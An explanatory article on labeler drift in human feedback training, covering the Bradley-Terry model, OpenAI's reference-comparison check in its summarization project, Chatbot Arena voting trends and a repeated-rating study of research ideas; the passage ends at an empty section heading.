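# Labeler drift in long-running human feedback projects and its detection with reference comparisons

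## Preference labels and the ways they can change over time

Labeler drift is a gradual change, over weeks or months, in the criteria people apply when they judge an AI system's outputs. It is a concern in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training AI systems, mostly language models, on human judgments of their outputs. Developers use these judgments where no answer key exists, such as when deciding which of two summaries is better. The people who make the judgments are labelers (also called raters, annotators or workers), and each choice they make is a label. If labelers change their idea of a good summary halfway through a project, the labels from before and after that point record different things, although they look identical in the dataset.

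### How a human feedback project runs

A project starts with a set of prompts, which can be questions, instructions or, for summarization, posts to shorten. A model produces two outputs for a prompt, and a labeler reads both and picks the better one. Once there are enough labels, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, higher for the kind of output labelers tend to prefer. Then they train the policy, the model they want to improve. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the policy toward outputs that score higher.

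*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on training models to summarize Reddit posts, describes a repeating cycle in which the improved policy supplies new outputs for labelers to compare. New comparisons are useful because a reward model can lose accuracy quickly on outputs unlike those it saw in training, and each improvement to the policy changes the outputs. For this reason, Meta gathered fresh comparisons from its latest chat model before each new round of training, as described in *Llama 2* (2023). Meta collected the labels in weekly batches, and by the end it had more than a million comparisons and had trained five successive versions of the model.

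### From choices to scores

The step from choices to numbers rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a score, and that the chance of a labeler preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores a and b:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. The natural logarithm of the odds converts an observed share back into a difference in scores. If labelers prefer A in 60% of comparisons, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the score difference is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

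Reward model training runs this calculation over thousands of pairs. For each label, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred output's score minus the other's. Given 100 labels on one pair, 60 for A and 40 for B, the total loss is smallest when A's score is 0.405 higher than B's. Adding 10 to every score changes no predicted preference, because the predictions depend only on differences between scores. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

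The formula does not include time. Suppose labelers later prefer A in 70% of comparisons. The implied difference is now 0.847, more than twice the old one, although neither text has changed. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that the usual training methods assume preferences stay the same and so treat any change as noise in the labels. They use a version of the model in which each score also depends on the date, σ(a(t) − b(t)). In this notation, labelers have drifted if the difference a(t) − b(t) for the same two outputs changes over time because the labelers' criteria have changed. The paper's experiments simulate the change, for instance by switching from one reward model to another while generating labels, so they test a remedy but do not measure how often real labelers drift.

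### What labeler drift consists of

Stiennon and colleagues used the term "labeler drift" for the possibility that "the set of criteria used by labelers to evaluate summaries gradually shifts". They thought this could happen as existing labelers did more of the task or as the project hired new ones.

Within-labeler drift is change in the same people over time. A labeler who has read several hundred summaries may start to catch invented details that she missed in her first week, or may tire of a stock opening phrase that once seemed harmless. Pool change comes from people joining or leaving, and can shift the labels even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half the labels in a batch come from people who prefer output A to output B 70% of the time, and half from people who prefer it 50% of the time. A is then preferred in 60% of the batch's labels. If the project hires more people from the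 first group, so that they supply three quarters of the labels, the figure rises to 65%. It would also rise to 65% if the pool stayed the same and everyone's rate of preferring A went up by five points. Only a record of who gave each label can distinguish the two cases.

New labelers may also differ systematically from those who joined earlier. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) argue in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that people who start judging AI systems later have already encountered better ones elsewhere, so they may apply a higher standard from their first judgment. Changes in the labeler pool and drift within individual labelers can then shift the labels in the same direction at the same time.

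Labelers can also become less careful over time, which is different from changing their criteria. *CIFAR-10H* is a collection of human labels for small photographs of objects, in which people were right 94.9% of the time on average. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) finds 18 people in that collection whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The photographs have right answers, so these people presumably grew tired or careless rather than changing their idea of what a truck is. Preference labels have no right answers, which makes it harder to tell carelessness from a change in criteria. One clue is that pure guessing pulls every preference toward 50%, while new criteria can move a preference either way.

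### What else can move the choices

Annotators are inconsistent, but inconsistency is drift only when their labels shift systematically over time. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical figure in research papers, included a small check of its two annotators. When 80 items were repeated without notice, one annotator gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67. The first annotator changed labels to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which is consistent with random error. The second annotator's results are less clear, because that person called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labeled on a different day, with no trend within either batch. One annotator and two batches are too little to settle much, but a shift in level between periods is a better sign of drift than a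 low rate of exact repeats. Preference datasets also contain a lot of inconsistency that isn't drift. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two of these datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and finds that the typical annotator often scores similar prompts inconsistently.

Random error shrinks as labels accumulate. In the OpenAI project, the majority choice of three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that independent errors centered on a stable preference tend to cancel, but collecting more labels does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, whatever its cause, even if the labelers never influence one another. They hypothesize that stressful working conditions could cause such a shift and propose a way to test this, but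 they did not measure any drift themselves.

Stable disagreement is a separate case. One labeler may prefer short answers and another thorough ones for as long as a year. If both keep supplying the same share of the labels, the batch totals don't change. The disagreement matters for drift when those shares change, as in the hiring example above.

The project itself also changes, often on purpose, and those changes can shift labelers' choices even when their criteria stay fixed. Meta's labelers marked how strongly they preferred an answer, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure", and over successive batches a growing share of labels fell in that weakest category. *Llama 2* links the trend to better models entering the comparisons, since two good answers are harder to separate than a good one and a bad one. The trend therefore does not necessarily mean that the labelers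 became less decisive. The prompts also seem to have become harder from batch to batch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, for the next generation of models, Meta deliberately raised the complexity of the prompts as the model improved.

Labeling instructions change as developers find out what they want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the report on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the instructions evolved over the project. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeler who followed both sets of instructions would have changed criteria at the developers' request. It makes sense to separate such a change from drift, since the developers know its date and can account for it. Interface changes also affect labels. Without a neutral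 midpoint on the scale, labelers must choose between answers they consider about equal, so adding or removing the midpoint changes the data immediately.

### Relative and absolute judgments

A label's exposure to drift depends partly on the question the labeler is asked. Labelers make a relative judgment when they choose the better of two outputs, and an absolute judgment when they decide whether an output is good enough or score it on a scale. In Lambert's examples from *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, a labeler makes an absolute judgment by rating a sentence about Paris 4 out of 5, and a relative judgment by preferring a longer answer with some history to the bare answer "Paris." Lambert notes that almost everyone trains on relative judgments and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Projects still mix the two. For its safety data, Meta recorded both which answer the labeler preferred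 and whether each answer was safe.

An absolute judgment depends on the labeler's internal standard, which can change. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of voting on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and may also declare both bad. The voter perceives some quality in each answer and has a minimum threshold. If neither answer reaches the threshold, the vote is "both are bad"; otherwise the better answer wins. For example, if the answers have qualities of 6 and 5 and the threshold is 4, the first answer wins. If the threshold rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the voter would still rank the first answer above the second.

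The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores, a and b, so the predicted preference stays the same if a labeler becomes equally harsher toward both. Relative judgments can still drift if labelers change how much they value different qualities. Suppose output A is accurate but leaves something out, and output B covers everything but invents a detail. Labelers who at first care most about coverage will choose B, but they will switch to A if they gradually come to care more about accuracy.

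### Why the length of a project matters

Long-running projects collect labels in many batches, and their developers then use the labels as if they had all arrived together. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on every label they had collected so far. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each with new preference labels, and trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time. If the labelers' criteria changed along the way, a reward model trained on the pooled labels learns a mix of the old and new criteria. For direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model, Meta used mainly the latest batches. It said this was to match the current policy's outputs and did not mention drift.

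Drift also distorts comparisons between policies, where it is harder to notice. A common measure of a policy is how often labelers prefer its outputs to a fixed set of human-written ones. Suppose one policy scores 55% in March and its successor scores 60% in September. The gain may come from a better policy, or it may come from labelers liking the human-written texts less than they did in March, in which case the March policy would also score 60% if judged again in September.

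To detect labeler drift, a project needs something in each batch that does not change. It can keep one model, or a set of that model's saved outputs, as a baseline and ask labelers to compare baseline outputs with reference outputs, which are fixed texts that people usually wrote. It repeats these comparisons in each batch, as OpenAI did in its summarization project, and tracks how often labelers prefer the reference. The pairs include no outputs from the policies under training, so if that rate changes by more than chance allows, the policies' improvement cannot be the reason, and a change in the labelers is a likely cause.

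## The check in OpenAI's summarization project

Stiennon and colleagues describe their check for labeler drift in one paragraph of an appendix and give its result in a single sentence. The rest of the appendix covers how OpenAI supervised its labelers and how many labels of each kind they produced, which helps readers judge the result.

### How OpenAI supervised its labelers

OpenAI watched its labelers closely because, in an earlier project that included summarization, labelers had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time the researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers, talked through disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for a larger group recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries.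 For some comparisons, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

For each comparison, a labeler first read the two summaries without the Reddit post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. The labeler then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Most comparisons went to one person, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions were also given to others. The researchers used these shared answers as a rough measure of quality and showed labelers where they disagreed. The researchers also ran a chat room, held office hours, made occasional video calls and fired the weakest performers.

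All this contact probably helped keep the labelers' criteria stable. It could also have shifted them, since researchers who changed their minds about what makes a good summary would have passed the change on to all the labelers through their feedback. The procedures also became more rigorous as the project went on, so labelers worked under slightly different conditions in early and late batches.

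The researchers occasionally labeled comparisons themselves to see how well the labelers matched them. On pairs of summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. The paper's error bars show one standard error. If the ± figures do too, the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it isn't good evidence that labelers applied the criteria more consistently than the researchers did. Across tasks, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

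### Why agreement rates are not enough

Agreement rates are a poor way to detect drift that all labelers share. Suppose each labeler independently prefers summary A to summary B 60% of the time. Two labelers then agree in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. If every labeler's preference for A falls to 40%, agreement stays at 52%, although most choices are now for B.

Comparing labelers with researchers helps only a little here. If the share of labels for A drops from 60% to 40% while the researchers still prefer A 60% of the time, agreement between the two groups falls only from 52% to 48%. Agreement would change more on pairs where one summary is clearly better, but the rate alone would not show which summary labelers now chose more often. If the researchers' criteria shift along with the labelers', agreement may not fall at all.

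### What the appendix reports

Stiennon and colleagues worried that drift among experienced or new labelers might lead them to disagree more with the researchers, and that some policies might become more or less preferred over time. The researchers could detect growing disagreement through their own labeling. To guard against drift more generally, OpenAI included reference comparisons in most batches, pairing summaries from a supervised baseline with reference summaries. The supervised baseline was a model trained to imitate human-written summaries but not yet trained on preferences. Reddit users had written the reference summaries for their own posts.

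The reference win rate is the share of these comparisons in which labelers preferred the reference summary. According to the paper, it generally "stayed relatively constant, within noise".

OpenAI also scored its policies by how often labelers preferred their summaries to the reference summaries, so a change in this rate gives a rough idea of how far drift could distort those scores. In the final evaluation, the 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback scored 61%, and a supervised model ten times its size scored 43%. Drift of two or three points could not explain an 18-point gap, but it could matter when two policies score almost the same.

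### How much the label counts can support

The paper gives no series of rates, confidence interval or statistical test, and no figure for the size of the "noise". It does list the labels used to train each reward model, from which one can estimate how precise the check could have been.

The list also shows that the baseline changed during the project. OpenAI trained four successive small baselines, which it called sup1, sup2, sup3 and sup4, and compared each with the reference summaries. Each reward model trained on all the labels collected so far, so the difference in size between one training set and the next is the number of new labels at each stage.

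| Baseline | Parameters | Labels against reference summaries | Share of that stage's new labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sup1 | 750 million | 5,404 | 50% | ±1.3 points |
| sup2 | 1.3 billion | 12,779 | 41% | ±0.9 points |
| sup3 | 1.3 billion | 438 | 8% | ±4.7 points |
| sup4 | 1.3 billion | 1,335 | 8% | ±2.7 points |

The margins assume a reference win rate near 50% and independent labels; the formula is in the discussion of alarms. The exact rate makes little difference, since even at 57% the margins would be only about 1% narrower. The assumption of independence matters more because labels from the same person tend to be similar, which probably makes the true margins wider.

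Each margin also pools all the labels for one baseline, but a drift check has to compare batches. The paper does not report how OpenAI spread the comparisons. If it divided them evenly over four batches for each baseline, sup2 would have about 3,200 labels per batch, and a difference between two batches would have to exceed about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Sup4 would have about 334 labels per batch, and the difference would have to exceed about 7.6 points.

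The "within noise" finding could therefore be fairly strong for the middle of the project but weak for the end. This is unfortunate because by the end labelers had the most experience and gradual drift had had the most time to build up. OpenAI also compared larger supervised models with the references, including 1,424 labels for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of sup3, but those labels belong to a different baseline and cannot simply be added to the others.

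The reference win rate could also have fallen when OpenAI replaced the sup1 baseline with sup2, even if no labeler had changed, because later models benefited from better training settings and cleaner data. A steady rate across baselines could also hide drift. If a better baseline lowers the reference win rate by 3 points while labelers become 3 points more favorable to the references, the rate stays the same.

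Running the old and new baselines side by side for a few batches would help to separate the two effects. The training sets contain no such overlap for sup1 and sup2, since the number of sup1 comparisons stays at 5,404 after OpenAI started using sup2. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers judged the rate separately for each baseline or followed one series through all four. It also doesn't say whether they reused saved baseline summaries or sampled new ones for each batch.

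The same list includes the reference comparisons among the labels used to train reward models, so the paper does not show that OpenAI held them out for monitoring. Training on them doesn't bias the reference win rate, because the supervised baselines learned from human-written summaries rather than preference labels. Labelers' choices in one batch therefore could not improve the baseline in the next. Using the labels twice also meant that the check needed little extra labeling. But if the labelers drifted, the reward model was trained on the drifted reference comparisons along with all the other labels. A project that also uses these comparisons to test its reward model needs to keep some out of training.

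### What a recount would need

Outsiders have much of the data needed to work out the missing series. Each comparison that Stiennon and colleagues released includes a coded identifier for the labeler, a batch number, the name of the policy behind each summary, the labeler's choice and usually a confidence rating. In their example record, a labeler in batch 9 preferred the human-written summary to one from a trained policy, with a confidence of 8. Batches 3 to 10 contain the training labels, and later batches are mainly for evaluation.

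An analyst could recompute the series by selecting the comparisons between one baseline and the reference summaries, grouping them by batch, and calculating how often labelers chose the reference. Repeating the calculation for only the labelers who worked on several batches would help separate drift within individual labelers from changes in the labeler pool. The example record has no date, though. The batch numbers presumably follow the order in which OpenAI sent the batches out, but they don't show how much time passed between batches.

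In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarization project and counted the comparisons in the released files. Their counts show two things that would complicate a recount.

The released files contain more labels than the paper lists. Huang and colleagues found 92,858 comparisons in the training portion, while OpenAI describes a dataset of 64,832. They counted 7,947 comparisons of sup1 with the reference summaries instead of 5,404, and 18,065 for sup2 instead of 12,779. The extra labels may come from several people answering the shared questions, but neither source explains the difference. An analyst would have to settle this first, because counting repeated judgments of the same pair as independent would make the margins of error too narrow.

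The other complication is that one baseline, sup4, appears under more than one name. Most of the sup4 comparisons used summaries sampled at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The validation data, which OpenAI held out from training, also has 934 comparisons between reference summaries and a policy labeled simply "sup4", presumably sampled at temperature 0, as in OpenAI's final evaluations. OpenAI found that very low temperatures gave better summaries, so combining the two sets could shift the reference win rate even if the labelers hadn't changed.

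If only the 0.7 setting is used, 1,667 comparisons remain in the training portion and 3,252 in the validation portion. Together they would give a margin of about 1.4 points, roughly half the margin for sup4 in the table above. Sup4 is therefore a better candidate for a recount than it appears from the paper's own figures, provided the comparisons are spread over enough batches.

Huang and colleagues did not calculate the reference win rate by batch, which would have directly tested OpenAI's statement. They did report how often their reward models predicted the labelers' choices in each batch. The accuracy of their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, ranged from 63.4% in batch 14 to 77.1% in batch 18. The batches contained different kinds of pairs, so this range is not good evidence that the labelers changed. The validation portion has 241 distinct pairings of policies, compared with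 47 in the training portion, and some pairings are much harder to judge than others. Huang and colleagues also note that OpenAI documented the batches sparsely.

### Reports from later projects

There is little public evidence that later projects used reference comparisons. The better-known ones described other kinds of monitoring, though some developers may run reference comparisons without publishing the results.

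In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI also had people who had supplied none of the training labels judge its models' outputs. This tests whether a model has learned preferences that other labelers share. However, it compares two groups and does not follow either one over time, so both could drift together without the comparison revealing it.

Reference comparisons would have suited Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2. The share of weak preferences grew, which Meta attributed to better models, but labelers could also have become less decisive. Including the same pairs in every batch would have helped distinguish these explanations, because labels on those pairs should not weaken just because the models under training improve.

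More recent writing recognizes the problem but adds few measurements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" in a table of common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose hypothesis about stressful working conditions was discussed earlier, propose a more detailed audit. It would check whether labels shift over a working session or over calendar time, and whether the shifts coincide with events such as new instructions or a new model version. Labels that stay stable after controlling for prompt topic, model version and instructions would count against their hypothesis.

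Missing records make such audits difficult for outsiders. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the labelers, and that they usually lack information about workload, breaks and what a labeler had read before. With timestamps alone, an outsider can detect a sudden change in the labels but cannot tell whether individual labelers drifted or the pool of labelers changed. Only someone with a developer's private records could test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction, that labelers' preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material. OpenAI's summarization release, by contrast, includes labeler identifiers but apparently no dates.

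## How far people's standards move when they judge AI outputs

OpenAI saw no drift beyond noise in its reference comparisons, but these came from one closely supervised project. Two later studies also compared people's judgments of the same material at different times. One used more than a million votes from the public, and in the other, 63 scientists rated the same research idea twice. The public became much harder to satisfy, but its choices between two answers hardly changed in the months with the most data. The scientists' ratings varied so much between the two occasions that a shared shift is hard to detect.

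### Votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, the public website described earlier. Visitors write their own prompts, then pick the better of two answers, declare a tie, or reject both. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote. The researchers kept only votes on pairs in which neither model changed. Some of these models were dated versions that a company offered as fixed, and others had a single published set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

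A simple monthly average of these votes would be misleading, because stronger models kept replacing weaker ones. Suppose voters choose "both are bad" 30% of the time for a pair of weak models and 10% of the time for a pair of strong ones. In an early month, the weak pair gets 80% of the votes and the strong pair gets the rest, so the overall "both are bad" share is 26%. Later, voters have become harsher, and the rates rise to 35% and 15%. But the weak pair now gets only 20% of the votes, so the overall share falls to 19% even though voters are harder to satisfy.

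Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each pair only with itself. In simplified form, their model is:

share of "both are bad" votes = αₚ + β × (months since May 2023)

Here αₚ is a separate constant, or fixed effect, for each pair of models p. It accounts for how good the two models are, so β, the monthly change, depends only on how votes on the same pair change over time. In the example above, this method would recover the 5-point rise.

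In the real votes, the share averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The table gives this estimate and the other most relevant ones.

| Outcome | Votes compared | Change per month (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | Same pair, whole period | +1.71 | 0.18 |
| "Both are bad" | Same pair, 2024 only | +1.91 | 0.23 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes for one answer | Same pair, 2024 only | 0.00 | 0.13 |
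| "Both are bad" | Same voter over time | +1.90 | 0.13 |
| "Both are bad" | Same voter on the same pair | +2.30 | 0.68 |
| "Both are bad" | First votes only, by month of arrival | +1.25 | 0.13 |

The rise is visible without a statistical model. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The late votes came on average 5.3 months after the early ones.

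Across the whole site, however, the share barely changed, rising from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Models improved so much over that period that one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first, but voters also became harsher, which roughly offset the improvement.

Most of the votes on unchanged pairs (92%) came in 2024, and the typical pair received votes for only about two months. The trend over the whole period therefore comes from linking many short, overlapping series. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, mostly pairs of early open models, the rise was smaller, at 1.10 points a month.

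### Choices between two answers

To see whether relative judgments had also shifted, Chen and colleagues measured how often voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model, as ranked by a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes. The average was 66.7%. This share showed no trend from January to August 2024, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

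In the earlier months, by contrast, the stronger model's share fell. During 2023 it dropped as much as 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onward it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. Chen and colleagues note that the site had few votes then, on a small set of early models. Still, a falling share could mean that voters had become less attentive or less able to tell the answers apart, or that the stronger models had got worse.

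The linear trend for the whole period, +0.13 points a month, hardly reflects this fall because about nine in ten of the votes used to calculate it date from 2024. The evidence that relative judgments hold steady therefore covers little more than seven months, and the votes from the eight months before that are some evidence that they don't.

Averaging over many pairs can also hide drift. Suppose voters come to prefer shorter answers. The stronger model's share of votes, initially 65%, might rise to 70% in pairs where it writes briefly and fall to 60% in pairs where it writes at length. If both kinds of pair get the same number of votes, the average stays at 65%. Reference comparisons usually involve a single baseline, so the same change in taste could move the reference win rate by 5 points.

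The calculation also leaves out the growing group of Arena voters who rejected both answers. Many preference projects make labelers choose a winner even when both outputs are poor. Nobody knows which answers these voters would have picked if they had been forced to choose, or whether their choices would have stayed the same.

With those reservations, the 2024 result is consistent with OpenAI's steady reference win rate. If a project also asks labelers whether each output is acceptable, drift is a bigger concern for those answers than for the comparisons.

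### Returning voters and newcomers

Votes could become harsher because individual labelers drift or because the pool of labelers changes. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues used a coded identifier in the site's log, which comes from the voter's network address. They compared earlier and later votes from the same identifier, using the 24,508 identifiers with votes spread over at least a month. These made up only 6% of identifiers but accounted for 29% of the votes. Their "both are bad" share rose by 1.90 points a month, slightly faster than the overall rate. Among votes by the same identifier on the same pair, cast more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points, but this estimate is less precise because it uses only 11,642 votes.

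Newcomers also became harsher. Chen and colleagues took only the first recorded vote for each identifier and compared people by when they arrived. The chance of a "both are bad" vote on the same pair rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. For people who arrived in August 2024, it was 11.6 points higher than for those who arrived in May 2023. A project in a similar position could not count on new hires to restore the original standard.

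Network addresses don't reliably identify individual labelers, though. People in an office or household may share one address, so some of the apparent change in a labeler's standards may come from one person replacing another. Someone who returns on a different network looks like a newcomer. People who joined later may also have differed from earlier labelers in ways unrelated to their experience with AI.

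### Prompts, models and the website

The rise might be due to visitors asking harder questions over time. The log contains no text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare votes on identical prompts. They instead controlled for the prompt's language and length, whether it involved code or math, seven difficulty tags, and whether the conversation had several turns. This reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. Among easy, single-turn English prompts, the rise was 1.30 points. The group closest to a fixed set of prompts was the one the log marks as frequently repeated. The estimate for that group was 1.61 points, but its standard error of 0.96 is too large to rule out no change.

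A company can also change how it runs a model without changing the version, for instance by limiting answer length. For pairs of models whose answer lengths stayed stable, the rise was 1.16 points a month. Changes to the website don't seem to explain the rise either. When Chen and colleagues looked only at trends between updates to the voting page, the estimate varied from 1.03 to 2.61 depending on which updates they counted. In the last week of the data, traffic surged and "both are bad" votes jumped. Leaving that week out reduces the main estimate to 1.56.

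If voters had become harder to satisfy in general, the share of "both are bad" votes should have risen by similar amounts for different models. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. The share rose significantly for seventeen of them, and the average trend was 1.40 percentage points a month. Someone who tracked only one of those models might have concluded that it was getting worse.

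For each model, the researchers then used pairs that did not include it to estimate each month's change, and subtracted that change from the model's own results. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. This subtraction is a form of re-anchoring, a remedy discussed in a later section.

The correction shows that most of the change was common to all the models, but not that it came from the voters. If prompts had become harder for every model, the correction would have removed that effect too. The evidence that voters changed comes from the other tests combined, especially the rise for the same voter on the same pair, and it would be stronger if some prompts had stayed the same throughout.

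Even if the rise came entirely from the voters, paid labelers may not change by the same amount. Arena visitors chose to take part, wrote their own prompts and had no instructions to follow. Labelers with written criteria and regular feedback probably have less room to change. But a labeler who compares outputs for months may see more of the improvement in AI systems than most Arena visitors do. The votes also end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards kept rising with later models.

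For these reasons, 1.71 points a month is a poor forecast for any particular project, but it shows how much absolute judgments can change. At that rate, a project that pooled six months of "acceptable or not" labels would mix standards about 10 points apart.

### One research idea rated twice

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) used a design closer to a reference comparison, because one item stayed the same across both of its surveys. In each survey, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas, usually a few weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, which was repeated without warning, was a human-written idea from a published paper close to the participant's field. Participants rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

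The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the result is compatible with no shift. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with several rules for removing outliers, the average rise stayed between 0.31 and 0.48, but it was statistically significant under only some of the rules.

Individual scores moved much more than the average. Test–retest reliability was 0.586, where 1 means the two sets of scores match exactly. Roughly speaking, 59% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between the participants and their ideas, and the rest came from changes between the surveys. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than ordinary inconsistency.

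The paper's title claims drift, but its data mostly show noise. The published figures imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, five times the average change of 0.44. If the true shift were that size, a study like this would need about 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. The shift may well be real, but 63 people with one repeated idea each are too few to establish it.

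Zhang and colleagues also checked whether participants had changed how much weight they gave each quality in their overall scores, and found no significant change. If participants' standards did shift, they seem to have become more lenient overall rather than changed which qualities they valued most, so the shift would matter less for relative judgments.

Zhang and colleagues used an automatic evaluator to pick six ideas for each participant from 100 candidates. After the first survey, they adjusted the evaluator to match the human ratings and had it pick six again from the same 100. Participants scored the new selection 0.29 points higher than the old one, which looks like a small improvement.

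The researchers then subtracted each participant's change on the repeated idea from that person's gain for the AI ideas. If someone had scored the repeated idea 6 the first time and 7 the second, they took one point off the gain. The average gain became −0.156, with a 95% interval from −0.766 to 0.454, and they concluded that the apparent gain had disappeared.

The interval after correction still includes the original gain of 0.29, so the data don't rule out that the tuning worked. Subtracting a single noisy rating adds that rating's noise to the result. The Arena correction uses far more votes per model, so noise affects it much less. The tuning study also had no group that saw a second selection from the untuned evaluator, which would have shown how much scores rise without tuning.

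### Practice and better outputs

Neither group could establish why people's judgments changed, but both tested some possible causes. One possible cause is practice. In the same calendar month, Arena votes from people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from people with fewer. But people who kept voting may have been more critical from the start. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter's votes over time and controlled for the number of earlier votes, the monthly rise fell from 1.90 to 1.50, so practice on the site could explain about a fifth of it.

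Zhang and colleagues ran a separate check on 24 people, who rated the same seven ideas in both surveys. The average score rose by 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. The researchers took this as a sign that familiarity with the survey does not by itself raise scores. However, these people's standards also had several weeks to change, so the small shift is about as much evidence against general drift as against an effect of familiarity.

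Practice can change which features people look for without making them better judges. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over successive rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but they tended to trust answers that cited more sources and often did not check whether those sources were real or relevant. If labelers learned the same habit, their relative judgments would also drift toward whichever output cites more sources.

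Some practice effects may end early. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the study of a rhetorical figure mentioned earlier, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. Fatigue can have the opposite effect later in a session. Two of the people whose accuracy fell in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* had passed the attention checks among their 200 photographs, so passing such checks does not guarantee steady accuracy.

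Chen and colleagues favor the explanation that labelers get used to better outputs. They draw on adaptation-level theory, a psychological theory that people judge each new thing against an average of what they have experienced. As AI systems improve, that average rises and the same answer looks worse. This would also explain why newcomers' first votes are harsher.

Chen and colleagues found no short-term version of this effect, in which seeing a strong answer makes a voter harsher in the next comparison. They could test this fairly directly because the site chose which models each voter saw. For every 100 points added to the rating of the better model in the previous comparison, the chance of a "both are bad" vote fell by 0.11 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they compared each voter's votes only with that same voter's other votes, the chance fell by 0.25 percentage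 points, so voters were slightly more lenient after seeing a strong model. The order of comparisons within a working session may therefore matter less than what a labeler has seen over several months.

The slower effect remains unproven. The average quality of models on Arena rose almost exactly in line with time, so no analysis of these votes can separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same period. The dates when new top models appeared don't help much either, because "both are bad" votes rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived but fell by 1.3 when GPT-4 Turbo did. The votes also can't show whether people raised their threshold or read more closely and noticed more flaws. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people first use stronger or weaker AI systems and then rate the same saved answers.

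The same theory could explain a rise in the scientists' scores. They scored the human-written ideas much higher than the AI-generated ones, so the repeated idea may have looked better after a survey full of weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible but could not isolate the effect.

In a preference project, labelers see outputs from policies that keep improving. If the newer policies are better in one particular respect, this could change the reference win rate. For example, labelers who are used to very complete summaries might start to penalize whichever of the two fixed texts leaves more out.

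### Criteria formed while grading

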